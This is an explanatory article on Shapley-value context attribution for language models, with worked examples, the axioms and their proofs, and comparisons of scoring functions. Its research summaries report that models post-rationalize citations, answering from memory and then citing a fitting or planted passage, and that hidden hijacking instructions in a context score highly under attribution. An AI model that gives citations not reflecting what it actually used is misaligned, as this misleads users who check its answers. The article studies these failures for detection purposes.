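# Shapley-value attribution of a language model's answer to the sentences of its context

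## How much of an answer comes from each sentence of the context

Context attribution identifies which parts of a context led a language model to its answer. The context is the text supplied with a question, such as a document from the user or several from a search tool. Here the parts are sentences, and each sentence gets a score for how much it contributed. Shapley-value attribution is one rule for computing the scores. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people who earn something together might divide it. A sentence's score is the average change in the answer's probability when that sentence is added, taken over all the orders in which the sentences could be added to an empty context.

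### The probability of a fixed answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer it picks one, appends it and repeats. The same probabilities also give a figure for an answer that already exists. For a context $C$, a question $Q$ and an answer with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

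$$p(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 1/2, and the second has probability 1/4 given the first, the whole answer has probability 1/8.

Attribution keeps the answer fixed and varies the context. The answer is usually the model's own response to the full context. To test a sentence, we delete it and compute the probability the model gives the same answer based on the remaining context. This takes one forward pass, the unit people use to measure how much compute these methods need. If the probability drops sharply, the model depended on the sentence. If it stays about the same, either the sentence had no effect or something else made up for its absence. The model doesn't generate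 any new text in these runs, so the probabilities don't show what it would have answered instead.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) set the task up in this form in *ContextCite*. They chose to delete sentences from the context, but note that a placeholder could replace each missing sentence instead. To attribute one statement in a long response, they keep the earlier part of the response as given text and measure only the probability of the chosen statement. The parts of the context could be whole documents or single words, but they mostly use sentences.

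In the five datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the average context length ranged from 32 sentences for news articles to 166 for Wikipedia articles, and the longest context had 872. Few of these sentences matter to any one statement. The researchers took statements written by Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and deleted the context's sentences one at a time. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. For 95% of the statements, at most 6 sentences were relevant when the model answered questions from Wikipedia, and at most 11 when it summarised news. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because when two sentences give the same fact, deleting either one can have little effect.

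The scores are useful largely because they are sparse. A reader checking an answer against 166 sentences can start with the six that influenced it. If those sentences support the answer, the check is short. If they don't, the model has probably misread them, and the reader knows where to look for the mistake. If no sentence has a high score, the answer may well have come from what the model learned in training.

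Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried a version of this check with the model itself as the reader. They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked whether its earlier answer followed from them. The probability it assigned to "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones better than when it had the entire context, but by at most 5%. When the researchers hid an instruction in the context that was meant to hijack the response, that instruction got the top score more than 95% of the time. These scores came from a fitted linear model, not the Shapley value, so they are evidence that deletion-based scores are useful in general, but they don't yet show which rule for computing them is best.

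### Cause and evidence

A sentence in the context may have caused the model to give its answer, or it may support the answer as evidence supports a claim. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the search for causes "contributive" attribution and the search for support "corroborative" attribution. The causes they had in mind were mainly training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context and chose to look for the sentences that caused the answer.

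The sentences that cause an answer may not support it, and vice versa. Suppose a text about a bridge mentions that the designer's husband was born in Sweden, and a model asked for the designer's own country of birth answers "Sweden". A search for supporting sentences finds none, but the sentence about the husband has a high causal score, which helps someone trying to repair the answer find the source of the error.

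A document can also support an answer without having caused it. If a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document saying that the capital is Berlin, the document supports the answer, but the model could very likely have given the answer without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* to explain what is wrong with many of the citations that models attach to their answers. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and a model answers from them.) They define a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that fits, the resulting citation is correct but unfaithful, and a reader can't tell it from a faithful one by looking.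 The paper calls this post-rationalization and reports it for up to 57% of citations in its experiments.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into another passage in the context, the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the television episode. This happened for 9% to 15% of the model's cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set built from web pages. Without the planted words, the model essentially never cited the passage chosen for planting,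 so the planting was responsible. These rates are far below the earlier 57%, but that figure was a maximum and came from a different model. The test directly measures only what moves a citation, so the cause of the answer has to be inferred. The results are still a good reason not to treat a model's own citations as a record of what it used.

Causal scores can be low for a passage that supports the answer if the model already knows that answer. In the Berlin case, deleting the document would barely change the probability of "Berlin", so the document would score near zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, induced this effect by training models further on a collection of documents so that they knew the contents, then compared the scores of the same passages before and after. Scores shifted downwards after the training for all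 three methods that score a passage by the answer's probability. The rankings also changed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between before and after was between 0.34 and 0.56 for the four methods tested.

Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score regardless of what the model already knows. That seems right if the scores are meant to serve as evidence. But if they are meant to explain what caused this particular model to answer as it did, a fact the model already knew should get a low score. Shapley values computed by deleting sentences measure this causal effect. A low value therefore shows that the model's answer depended little on a sentence, which may still be relevant to the subject.

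### Where the idea came from

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley looked for a number that measures what taking part in a game is worth to each player, given what every possible group of players could secure by cooperating. He showed that only one way of assigning this number satisfies three simple axioms. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the result as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics.

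To apply the Shapley value to machine learning, researchers treated a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the amount to divide among them. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) traces this use to 2001. It became widespread after Lundberg and Lee introduced the SHAP framework in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, and that the Shapley value is the only solution of that form with three properties they considered desirable. They credit three earlier methods with already computing Shapley values for predictions. *ContextCite* (2024) named the task of context attribution, and later work applied the Shapley value to it. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores single tokens of the context, and *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) treats its sentences or paragraphs as the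 players.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are made up, and the numbers are simple enough to follow by hand. The question is "In which country was the designer of the Alder Bridge born?", and the context has four sentences.

- **A.** Clara Webb designed the Alder Bridge.
- **B.** Clara Webb was born in Norway.
- **C.** Webb's country of birth is Norway.
- **D.** The Alder Bridge is red.

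The fixed answer is the model's output, "Norway". With no context, its probability is 1/32, since Norway is one of many countries the model might guess. Sentence A alone leaves the probability at 1/32, because it gives a name but no birthplace. B alone raises it to 1/16, because the text now mentions someone born in Norway, though nothing connects her to the bridge. C alone also gives 1/16, as do B and C together. A with B, C or both raises it to 1/2, because the model can then connect the bridge to the person and the person to Norway. D never changes the probability.

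A coalition is a subset of the sentences, shown to the model without the others. Four sentences make sixteen coalitions, counting the empty one and the full context. The value function $v$ assigns each coalition $S$ a number for how well it supports the answer, measured from the value with no context. In this example

$$v(S) = \log_2 p(\text{Norway} \mid S, Q) - \log_2 p(\text{Norway} \mid Q).$$

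Values are in bits, and each bit is one doubling of the answer's probability. The full context raises that probability from 1/32 to 1/2, which is four doublings, so its value is 4 bits. Subtracting the no-context term accounts for the probability the answer has without any context. Adding sentence D never changes the probability, so eight rows cover all sixteen coalitions.

| Sentences shown (with or without D) | Probability of "Norway" | Value in bits |
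|---|---|---|
| none | 1/32 | 0 |
| A | 1/32 | 0 |
| B | 1/16 | 1 |
| C | 1/16 | 1 |
| B, C | 1/16 | 1 |
| A, B | 1/2 | 4 |
| A, C | 1/2 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 1/2 | 4 |

The marginal contribution of a sentence $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change in value when the sentence joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. A sentence has one marginal contribution for each coalition it could join, and these can differ a lot. B contributes 1 bit to the empty context, 4 bits to a context that has A but not C, and nothing to any context that has C.

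The leave-one-out score uses only a sentence's last marginal contribution, which is the drop in value when that sentence alone is deleted from the full context. Deleting A lowers the value from 4 bits to 1, so A scores 3. Deleting either B or C changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score 0, the same as the sentence about the bridge's colour. The four scores add up to 3 bits, although the full context was worth 4.

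Leave-one-out measures influence in the most literal sense. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) say in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that tokens influence a model when removing them would substantially affect what it generates, and leave-one-out applies that test to each sentence in turn. It needs only one forward pass per sentence, plus one for the full context.

Adding the sentences to an empty context one at a time accounts for all 4 bits, but each sentence's share depends on the order. If the order is A, B, C, D, sentence B gets all 4 bits. If the order is B, A, C, D, sentence B gets 1 bit and A gets 3. In any order where C comes before B, B gets nothing.

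## The Shapley formula and the four axioms behind it

The gains add up to 4 bits in any order, because the values in between cancel. Let $v(AB)$ be the value of the coalition that contains A and B. In the order A, B, C, the gains are $v(A) - 0$, $v(AB) - v(A)$ and $v(ABC) - v(AB)$, and their sum is $v(ABC)$. Information theory has a similar result, the chain rule, by which the information that two sources give about a target equals what one gives alone plus what the other adds. The chain rule concerns an average over all possible outcomes, while the bits here concern one fixed answer, but the cancellation is the same. Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, describe the shares from any single sequence as "path-dependent" and average over the paths to address this. Shapley's formula likewise averages over the orders in which players can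 join a group one at a time.

### The average over orders

A context of $n$ sentences has $n!$ orders. Write $\pi$ for an order and $P_i^\pi$ for the set of sentences that come before sentence $i$ in it. The Shapley value of sentence $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\right].$$

This is the mean of the sentence's marginal contributions over all orders, each weighted equally. The orders are used only to calculate this mean. The model always receives a coalition's sentences in their original order, so $v$ depends on which sentences are present, not on the order in which they were added.

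The bridge example has 24 orders, but the six orders of A, B and C give the same averages, because sentence D adds nothing wherever it comes and doesn't change what the others add. Each of the six appears four times among the 24, once for each place D could take.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
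| B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Sentence A scores 2 bits, B and C score 1 each, and D scores 0. A scores 1 bit less than under leave-one-out because it adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first. The two sentences about Norway now get some credit for the answer.

### Where the weights come from

Many orders repeat the same comparison. The orders B, C, A and C, B, A both add sentence A to the coalition of B and C, for instance. Grouping the repeats turns the average over orders into a sum over coalitions. To do this, one has to count the orders in which exactly the sentences of $S$ come before $i$. Those sentences can come in $|S|!$ arrangements. Sentence $i$ follows them, and the remaining $n-|S|-1$ sentences can come in $(n-|S|-1)!$ arrangements. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number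 of orders gives the weight:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ sentences. Most papers print this version, including Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, who apply the Shapley value to the parts of a prompt.

With three sentences, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Sentence A adds 0 bits to the empty coalition and 3 bits to B, to C, or to B and C together. Its score is therefore $0/3 + 3/6 + 3/6 + 3/3 = 2$, as before.

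For any $n$, the weights of all coalitions of one size add up to $1/n$. The formula therefore gives a sentence's expected marginal contribution when we draw a size at random from 0 to $n-1$, and then draw a coalition of that size at random from the other sentences. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where "at random" has to mean this two-stage draw. If every coalition were equally likely, A would score 9/4 bits and B and C would score 5/4 each, for a total of 4.75 bits, which is more than the context is worth.

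In a long context the weights are very uneven. When scoring one sentence of a 32-sentence news article, the empty coalition has weight 1/32, while each of the about 300 million coalitions of 15 other sentences has a weight of roughly one ten-billionth. A sentence's effect on its own and its effect when added last to the rest of the text therefore count far more than its effect when added to any particular half of the text.

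### The four axioms

An attribution rule takes any value function $v$ and returns a score $\phi_i(v)$ for each sentence. The axioms are conditions on the rule, and they have to hold for every value function. Shapley values satisfy them for any value function, including a learned one, provided the empty set has value 0. *Shapley Context Pruning*, which trains a small network to predict the value of a set of sentences, applies the axioms to the value function instead when it warns that the learned function doesn't strictly satisfy all of them. A learned value function can misrepresent what the sentences are worth, but that doesn't violate the axioms.

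Shapley's 1953 paper had three axioms, but later authors usually list four. As Ay and colleagues explain, Shapley's "carrier" axiom combines two conditions that others state separately, efficiency and irrelevance.

Efficiency is the condition that the scores add up to the value of the full context:

$$\sum_{i \in N}\phi_i(v) = v(N).$$

In the example, the four scores must together account for all four doublings of the probability of "Norway". The condition presupposes $v(\emptyset) = 0$, which holds here because $v$ subtracts the no-context term. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that this is harmless because subtracting the same constant from every coalition's value leaves every marginal contribution unchanged. Leave-one-out scores aren't efficient. Their total is 1 bit too low in the bridge example, but it can also be too high. Naudot and colleagues give a case with two parts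 of a prompt that are worth nothing separately and 1 together. Deleting either part reduces the value from 1 to 0, so each part scores 1 and the total is 2.

Under symmetry, two sentences with the same effect get the same score. Formally, if

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\}) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\},$$

then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. Sentences B and C meet the condition, since each is worth 1 bit alone and 4 bits with A. Their wording and their place in the text are beside the point, except through what they do to the probability.

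The irrelevance axiom covers sentences such as D, which add nothing to any coalition. If $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. Game theorists call such a sentence a null player. Sentence C adds nothing to the full context, but it isn't a null player because it adds 1 bit to an empty one.

Additivity concerns two value functions, $v$ and $w$, on the same sentences:

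$$\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w).$$

If one function measures support for one answer and another measures support for a second answer, additivity requires a sentence's score for the sum of the two functions to equal the sum of its separate scores. Some papers, including *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, use a stronger version called linearity, which also requires that multiplying every value by a constant multiplies every score by the same constant. Changing units from bits to natural logarithms then only rescales the scores.

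The Shapley value meets all four conditions because it is an average over orders. The gains along each order sum to $v(N)$, so their averages do too. If two sentences have the same effect, swapping them in any order swaps their contributions, so their averages over all orders are equal. A null player contributes 0 in every order. A marginal contribution under $v + w$ is the sum of the contributions under $v$ and under $w$.

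Each axiom also excludes something. For every one of the four there is a simple rule that breaks it and keeps the other three.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | efficiency |
| Gains in the single order A, B, C, D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | irrelevance |
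| Equal shares for all but null players | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 4 | additivity |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | none |

A rule that gives equal shares to all players except null players seems fair and gives D no credit. Additivity is the only one of the four axioms that it violates.

### Adding up the tokens of an answer

Naudot and colleagues remark that additivity plays no part in their work, because they never combine value functions. They score a whole response by its similarity to the response to the full prompt. With log-probabilities, though, any answer of more than one token already has a value function that is a sum, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For an answer with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$,

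$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} v_t(S), \qquad v_t(S) = \log_2 \frac{p(r_t \mid S, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})}{p(r_t \mid Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})}.$$

By additivity, $\phi_i(v) = \sum_t \phi_i(v_t)$. A sentence's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for the tokens.

Suppose the model writes "Norway" as two tokens, "Nor" and "way". The probability of "Nor" is 1/2 if the context contains A and at least one of B and C, and 1/16 otherwise. After "Nor", the probability of "way" is 1 if the context contains B or C, which mention Norway. Otherwise it is 1/2, because the model might write "Northern Ireland" instead. Multiplying the two probabilities gives those in the original example. The Shapley values are as follows.

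| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nor" | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |
| "way" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Norway" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A influences only the first token, which determines the country the model names. The rest of the word depends only on B and C.

Dividing the total equally among all players except null players would violate additivity. That rule gives A, B and C 1 bit each for "Nor". For "way", A is a null player, so B and C get 1/2 bit each. Summed over the two tokens, A gets 1 bit and B and C get 3/2 each, but applying the rule directly to "Norway" gives all three 4/3. A sentence's score would then depend on whether we scored the answer whole or in pieces.

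One forward pass on a coalition gives the probability of every token in the fixed answer, so the same set of runs can be used to score a word, a statement or the whole response. By additivity, the score for a statement or response is the sum of its tokens' scores. The scores add because $v$ is a log-probability. If $v$ were the probability itself, the token probabilities would multiply, and the token scores generally wouldn't sum to the response's score.

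### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The proof that only the Shapley value meets the four axioms breaks a value function into very simple pieces, finds the scores for each piece and adds them. The pieces are unanimity games. For a non-empty set $T$ of sentences, the unanimity game $u_T$ has the value

$$u_T(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains all of } T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

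It describes a context in which the model needs every sentence of $T$ to learn anything, and no other sentence makes a difference.

Every value function is a sum of multiples of unanimity games, and in only one way. Suppose $v = \sum_T c_T u_T$ for some numbers $c_T$. At a coalition $S$, the games that contribute are those with $T$ inside $S$, so the numbers have to satisfy

$$v(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} c_T .$$

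One can solve this from the smallest sets upwards. For a single sentence, $c_T$ is just its value alone. For any larger set, $c_T$ is the value of the set minus the numbers already found for all its smaller subsets. At each step there is exactly one solution. Written out in full, it is

$$c_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R).$$

These numbers are called Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a set of sentences is its value beyond what its smaller subsets account for. In the example, sets that include D have dividend 0, and the other dividends are as follows.

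| Set | Value | Harsanyi dividend |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 4 | 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 |
| A, C | 4 | 4 − 0 − 1 = 3 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 − (0 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 − 1) = −3 |

The 3 bits for A and B come from synergy, since together they let the model connect the bridge to Norway. B and C have a negative dividend because each was credited with the same bit. The dividend of −3 for all three corrects a similar double count, because the connection to Norway is counted for A and B and again for A and C.

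Next, we apply the axioms to a single piece $c_T u_T$. A sentence outside $T$ never changes the value, so it gets 0 by irrelevance. Any two sentences inside $T$ are interchangeable, because a coalition that lacks both still lacks one after the other joins, so its value is 0 whichever one joins. All sentences in $T$ therefore get the same score by symmetry, and their scores add up to $c_T$ by efficiency, so each gets $c_T/|T|$. This also holds when $c_T$ is negative.

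Additivity then joins the pieces:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must give this number. The Shapley value satisfies them, so it is that rule. We can also check the number directly, because in the game $u_T$ each sentence in $T$ adds 1 exactly when it is the last member of $T$ to arrive, which happens in $1/|T|$ of the orders.

Sentence A belongs to the sets {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, so its score is $0 + 3/2 + 3/2 - 3/3 = 2$ bits. Sentence B's score is $1 + 3/2 - 1/2 - 3/3 = 1$ bit.

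Because Shapley values share each dividend equally, they can't distinguish redundancy from synergy. If two sources both carry the same single bit about a target, the dividends are 1, 1 and −1, and each source scores half a bit. If the target is instead 1 exactly when two random binary inputs differ, neither input alone gives any information about it, but both together determine it. The dividends are then 0, 0 and 1, and each input again scores half a bit. Ay and colleagues devised a finer breakdown that separates the two cases. They treat every subset of the inputs as a player, and a pair may join only after its members have joined. Averaging over the permitted orders gives the pair nothing in the first case and the whole bit in the second. They admit that counting those orders equally isn't straightforward to justify, since relabelling the inputs can't turn every permitted order into every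 other, but they justify it through an existing extension of Shapley's theory. The ordinary formula doesn't have this difficulty, because relabelling the sentences can turn any order into any other.

Shapley's original theorem was about superadditive games, according to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, which gives a simpler proof. In a superadditive game, two coalitions with no member in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. The bridge example isn't superadditive, because B and C are worth 1 bit each but only 1 bit together, and the same is likely to be true of any context that repeats itself. However, the proof above doesn't rely on superadditivity, and Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, state the theorem both for superadditive games and for all games.

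*Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the scores for a game $v$ even if they hold only for $v$, its subgames, and sums and differences of these. Someone who wants scores for one context therefore doesn't need to care how a rule would treat a unanimity game that no text produces. A subgame is what remains when the rest of the sentences have no effect, which here means attributing the same answer to a shortened context. For example, the piece for B and C equals the value function for the context "B, C" minus those for "B" alone and "C" alone. Every piece in the proof comes from shortened versions of the same text in this way.

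### Young's theorem: monotonicity in place of additivity

Additivity does most of the work in the proof and is the hardest of the four to defend as a matter of fairness. Basteck and Huettner call it a desirable technical property with arguably weaker normative appeal than the rest. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young showed that one can do without it. He kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced both additivity and irrelevance with strong monotonicity. Suppose $v$ and $w$ are value functions on the same sentences, perhaps from two different language models. If

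$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; w(S\cup\{i\}) - w(S) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ without } i,$$

then $\phi_i(v) \ge \phi_i(w)$. A sentence that adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as it does in another can't have a lower score there. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

A weaker condition, marginality, is enough. It requires a sentence to have the same score in two games whenever all its marginal contributions are the same in both. Irrelevance then follows. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, all sentences are interchangeable and their scores sum to 0, so each scores 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in this one, all 0, so it scores 0 too.

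Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a proof that the bridge example can illustrate. The proof moves to a different game in which one sentence keeps its marginal contributions and more of the sentences are interchangeable. In the original game, sentence A adds 0 bits to an empty context and 3 bits to B, to C, or to both. In the new game, any one of A, B and C is worth 0 bits, any two are worth 3 and all three are worth 6, with D still a null player. A makes the same marginal contributions in both games. A, B and C are interchangeable in the new game, so by symmetry and efficiency each scores 2 bits. By marginality, A must also score 2 in the original game. That leaves 2 bits for B and C, which are interchangeable in the original game, so each gets 1. In larger games, Pintér makes one more player interchangeable at each step until all of them are.

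Young's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and marginality also single out the Shapley value among strictly monotone games, those in which every player adds something to every coalition. Pintér notes that Shapley's original axioms do not. Such games have no null players, so the irrelevance axiom never applies and equal shares for all would meet every axiom. This matters for language models because a real sentence, even one about the colour of a bridge, will almost always change the answer's probability a little.

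Marginality is a strong demand, since it makes a sentence's score independent of how much the others achieve without it. Basteck and Huettner therefore looked for milder conditions and found two that protect against manipulation. The first, reallocation-proofness, requires that a group's combined score not rise when its members shift value among themselves while the group's total value, and whatever outsiders add to any part of it, stay the same. The second is that a group can't gain from a fall in its own value when every other coalition's value stays the same. Together with efficiency, symmetry and irrelevance, these two conditions again single out the Shapley value, for any number of players other than two.

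They worry that an analyst might rearrange a model's inputs to make a favoured group look important. Something similar could happen with text. Suppose someone rewords B so that it no longer raises the probability of "Norway" on its own and, together with A, raises it only to 1/4. C is as useful as before, and A still adds 3 bits to B, to C, or to both. B's score falls from 1 bit to 1/2 and C's rises from 1 to 3/2, while A's stays at 2. The rewording changes how B and C divide their 2 bits but can't increase that total.

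## Measuring what a set of sentences tells the model about the answer

The Shapley value divides whatever $v$ measures. Its axioms hold for every value function, so they don't help in choosing one. The bridge example uses $v(S) = \log_2 p(r \mid S, Q) - \log_2 p(r \mid Q)$, where $r$ is the fixed answer. TracLLM, which traces answers back through very long contexts, scores groups of passages by a difference of the same form. According to Trinh and colleagues, it then gives each passage the larger of this number and twice its leave-one-out score.

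### Bits of information about one answer

The difference between the answer's log-probability with the sentences and without them is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In information theory, this is the pointwise mutual information between the sentences and the answer, provided both probabilities come from the same joint distribution. They do only if the no-context probability equals the average of the with-context probabilities over all the texts the model might have received, weighted by how likely each text is.

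The bridge example can meet this condition. Suppose the text was equally likely to name any of 32 countries as Webb's birthplace, and the model gives the named country a probability of 1/2 and splits the rest equally among the other 31. "Norway" then has probability 1/2 if the text names Norway, which has a 1/32 chance, and 1/62 otherwise. The average is 1/64 + 1/64 = 1/32, which is the no-context probability.

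A real model need not meet this condition. It computes $p(r \mid Q)$ from a prompt with no context sentences, and it may respond to such a prompt differently, for instance by declining to answer. The number of bits is still a log-ratio, and the Shapley formula still works on it, but some results from information theory no longer apply. One of these is the symmetry of true pointwise information, which means that the context gives as much information about the answer as the answer gives about the context.

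A coalition has a negative value if it makes the answer less likely. Suppose the context also had a sentence E, "A guidebook gives Webb's birthplace as Sweden", which halved the probability of "Norway" whichever other sentences were present. E would score −1 bit, the other scores would stay the same, and the total would fall from 4 bits to 3.

The log-ratio can be negative for a single answer, but its mean over answers drawn from the model's own distribution given $S$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions with and without $S$, which is never negative. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, a method that scores individual tokens, uses this kind of divergence to measure the information lost when it masks a token. Unlike $v$, which is computed for one answer, a divergence measures how much the whole predicted distribution changes.

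### Probability, log-odds or a grade

Measured in raw probability, the value of a coalition $S$ is $p(r \mid S, Q) - p(r \mid Q)$. The full context has a value of 15/32, or about 47 percentage points. Sentence A adds nothing to an empty context, but it adds 14/32 when B, C or both are already present, so its Shapley value is two thirds of 14/32, or about 29 points. B and C get about 9 points each.

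Log-odds, $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$, are another option. A cruder option is to score the model's output 1 if it is "Norway" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model outputs "Norway" when the probability of "Norway" is 1/2, and some other country when that probability is 1/16 or less. The total gain then divides as follows.

| Value function | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability (bits) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
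| Log-odds | 53% | 24% | 24% | 0% |
| Raw probability | 62% | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong grade | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0% |

The shares differ because the scales give different weight to the rise from 1/32 to 1/16, which B or C can produce alone. This rise is a quarter of the total gain in bits, about a fifth in log-odds and a fifteenth in raw probability, and it doesn't change the grade. A's share is larger on the scales that give this rise less weight.

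Switching between bits and raw probability can also reverse the ranking of two sentences. Suppose B alone raised the probability to 1/8 and C alone left it at 1/32, but A and B together gave 1/4 while A and C together gave 1/2. The difference between B's and C's scores is the average of the difference without A and the difference with A. In bits, B is ahead by 2 without A and behind by 1 with A, so B scores half a bit more than C. In raw probability, B is ahead by 3/32 without A and behind by 8/32 with A, so C scores about 8 percentage points more than B.

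*The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) compared rankings of the tokens in real prompts when the score being explained was the generated token's probability, its log-probability or its logit, the raw number from which the model computes the probability. The rankings for probability and log-probability were quite different, with a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order. The other two pairs had correlations of 0.57 and 0.62. The comparison used only 120 short questions, and the rankings came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. The figures may be quite different for Shapley values of sentences.

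Log-probability gives a lot of weight to changes that hardly affect what the model writes. A sentence that raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand scores about 10 bits, though the model would almost never give that answer in either case. A sentence that raises the probability from 1/2 to 1 scores only 1 bit.

Raw probability works badly for long answers. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.9 under the full context, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.5%. A coalition that lowers each token's probability to 0.8 makes the answer about 360 times less likely, so the coalition looks nearly worthless even though every token is still likely. On a log scale, the answer's probability is 8.5 bits lower than under the full context.

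Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit a linear model, which is poorly suited to predicting a quantity confined between 0 and 1, so they chose log-odds. Log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal when probabilities are small but differ widely near 1. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.14 bits to the log-probability and 3.5 bits to the log-odds. Log-odds are also less convenient because, unlike log-probabilities, they can't be summed over an answer's tokens to get the value for the whole answer.

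### When the model returns only text

All three probability-based scales require the model to report the probability of a string that the user supplies. Many commercial models return only text, or the probabilities of only a few of the most likely tokens. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that a short list may not be enough. When important sentences are missing, the tokens of the original answer can become so improbable that they drop off the list.

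Their method, MExGen, can do without probabilities. The model writes a new output for each altered context, and a similarity measure turns the comparison with the original output into a number. They tried five such measures:

- the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning
- BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual tokens
- BARTScore, the probability that a second language model would write the original output given the new one
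- a close relative of BARTScore that uses a summarisation model
- the odds, according to a model trained to recognise entailment, that the original output implies the new one.

These measures are imperfect substitutes for log-probability. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained a small model's news summaries, the text-only rankings correlated with the log-probability ranking at 0.43 to 0.58. For a question-answering model, the correlations were 0.44 to 0.47. The five text-only measures agreed much more closely with each other, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.95. The researchers also removed the top-ranked parts of each text and measured the effect in several ways. The log-probability ranking did well on all of them, so they recommend using log-probability where it is available.

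In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, 57% thought that highlights based on BERTScore better explained how the model had produced its summary, against 35% for log-probability. The participants saw an article and a summary, but not how the summary changes when part of the article is missing, so they may have favoured highlights that resembled the summary. The researchers caution that the survey measured perceived fidelity.

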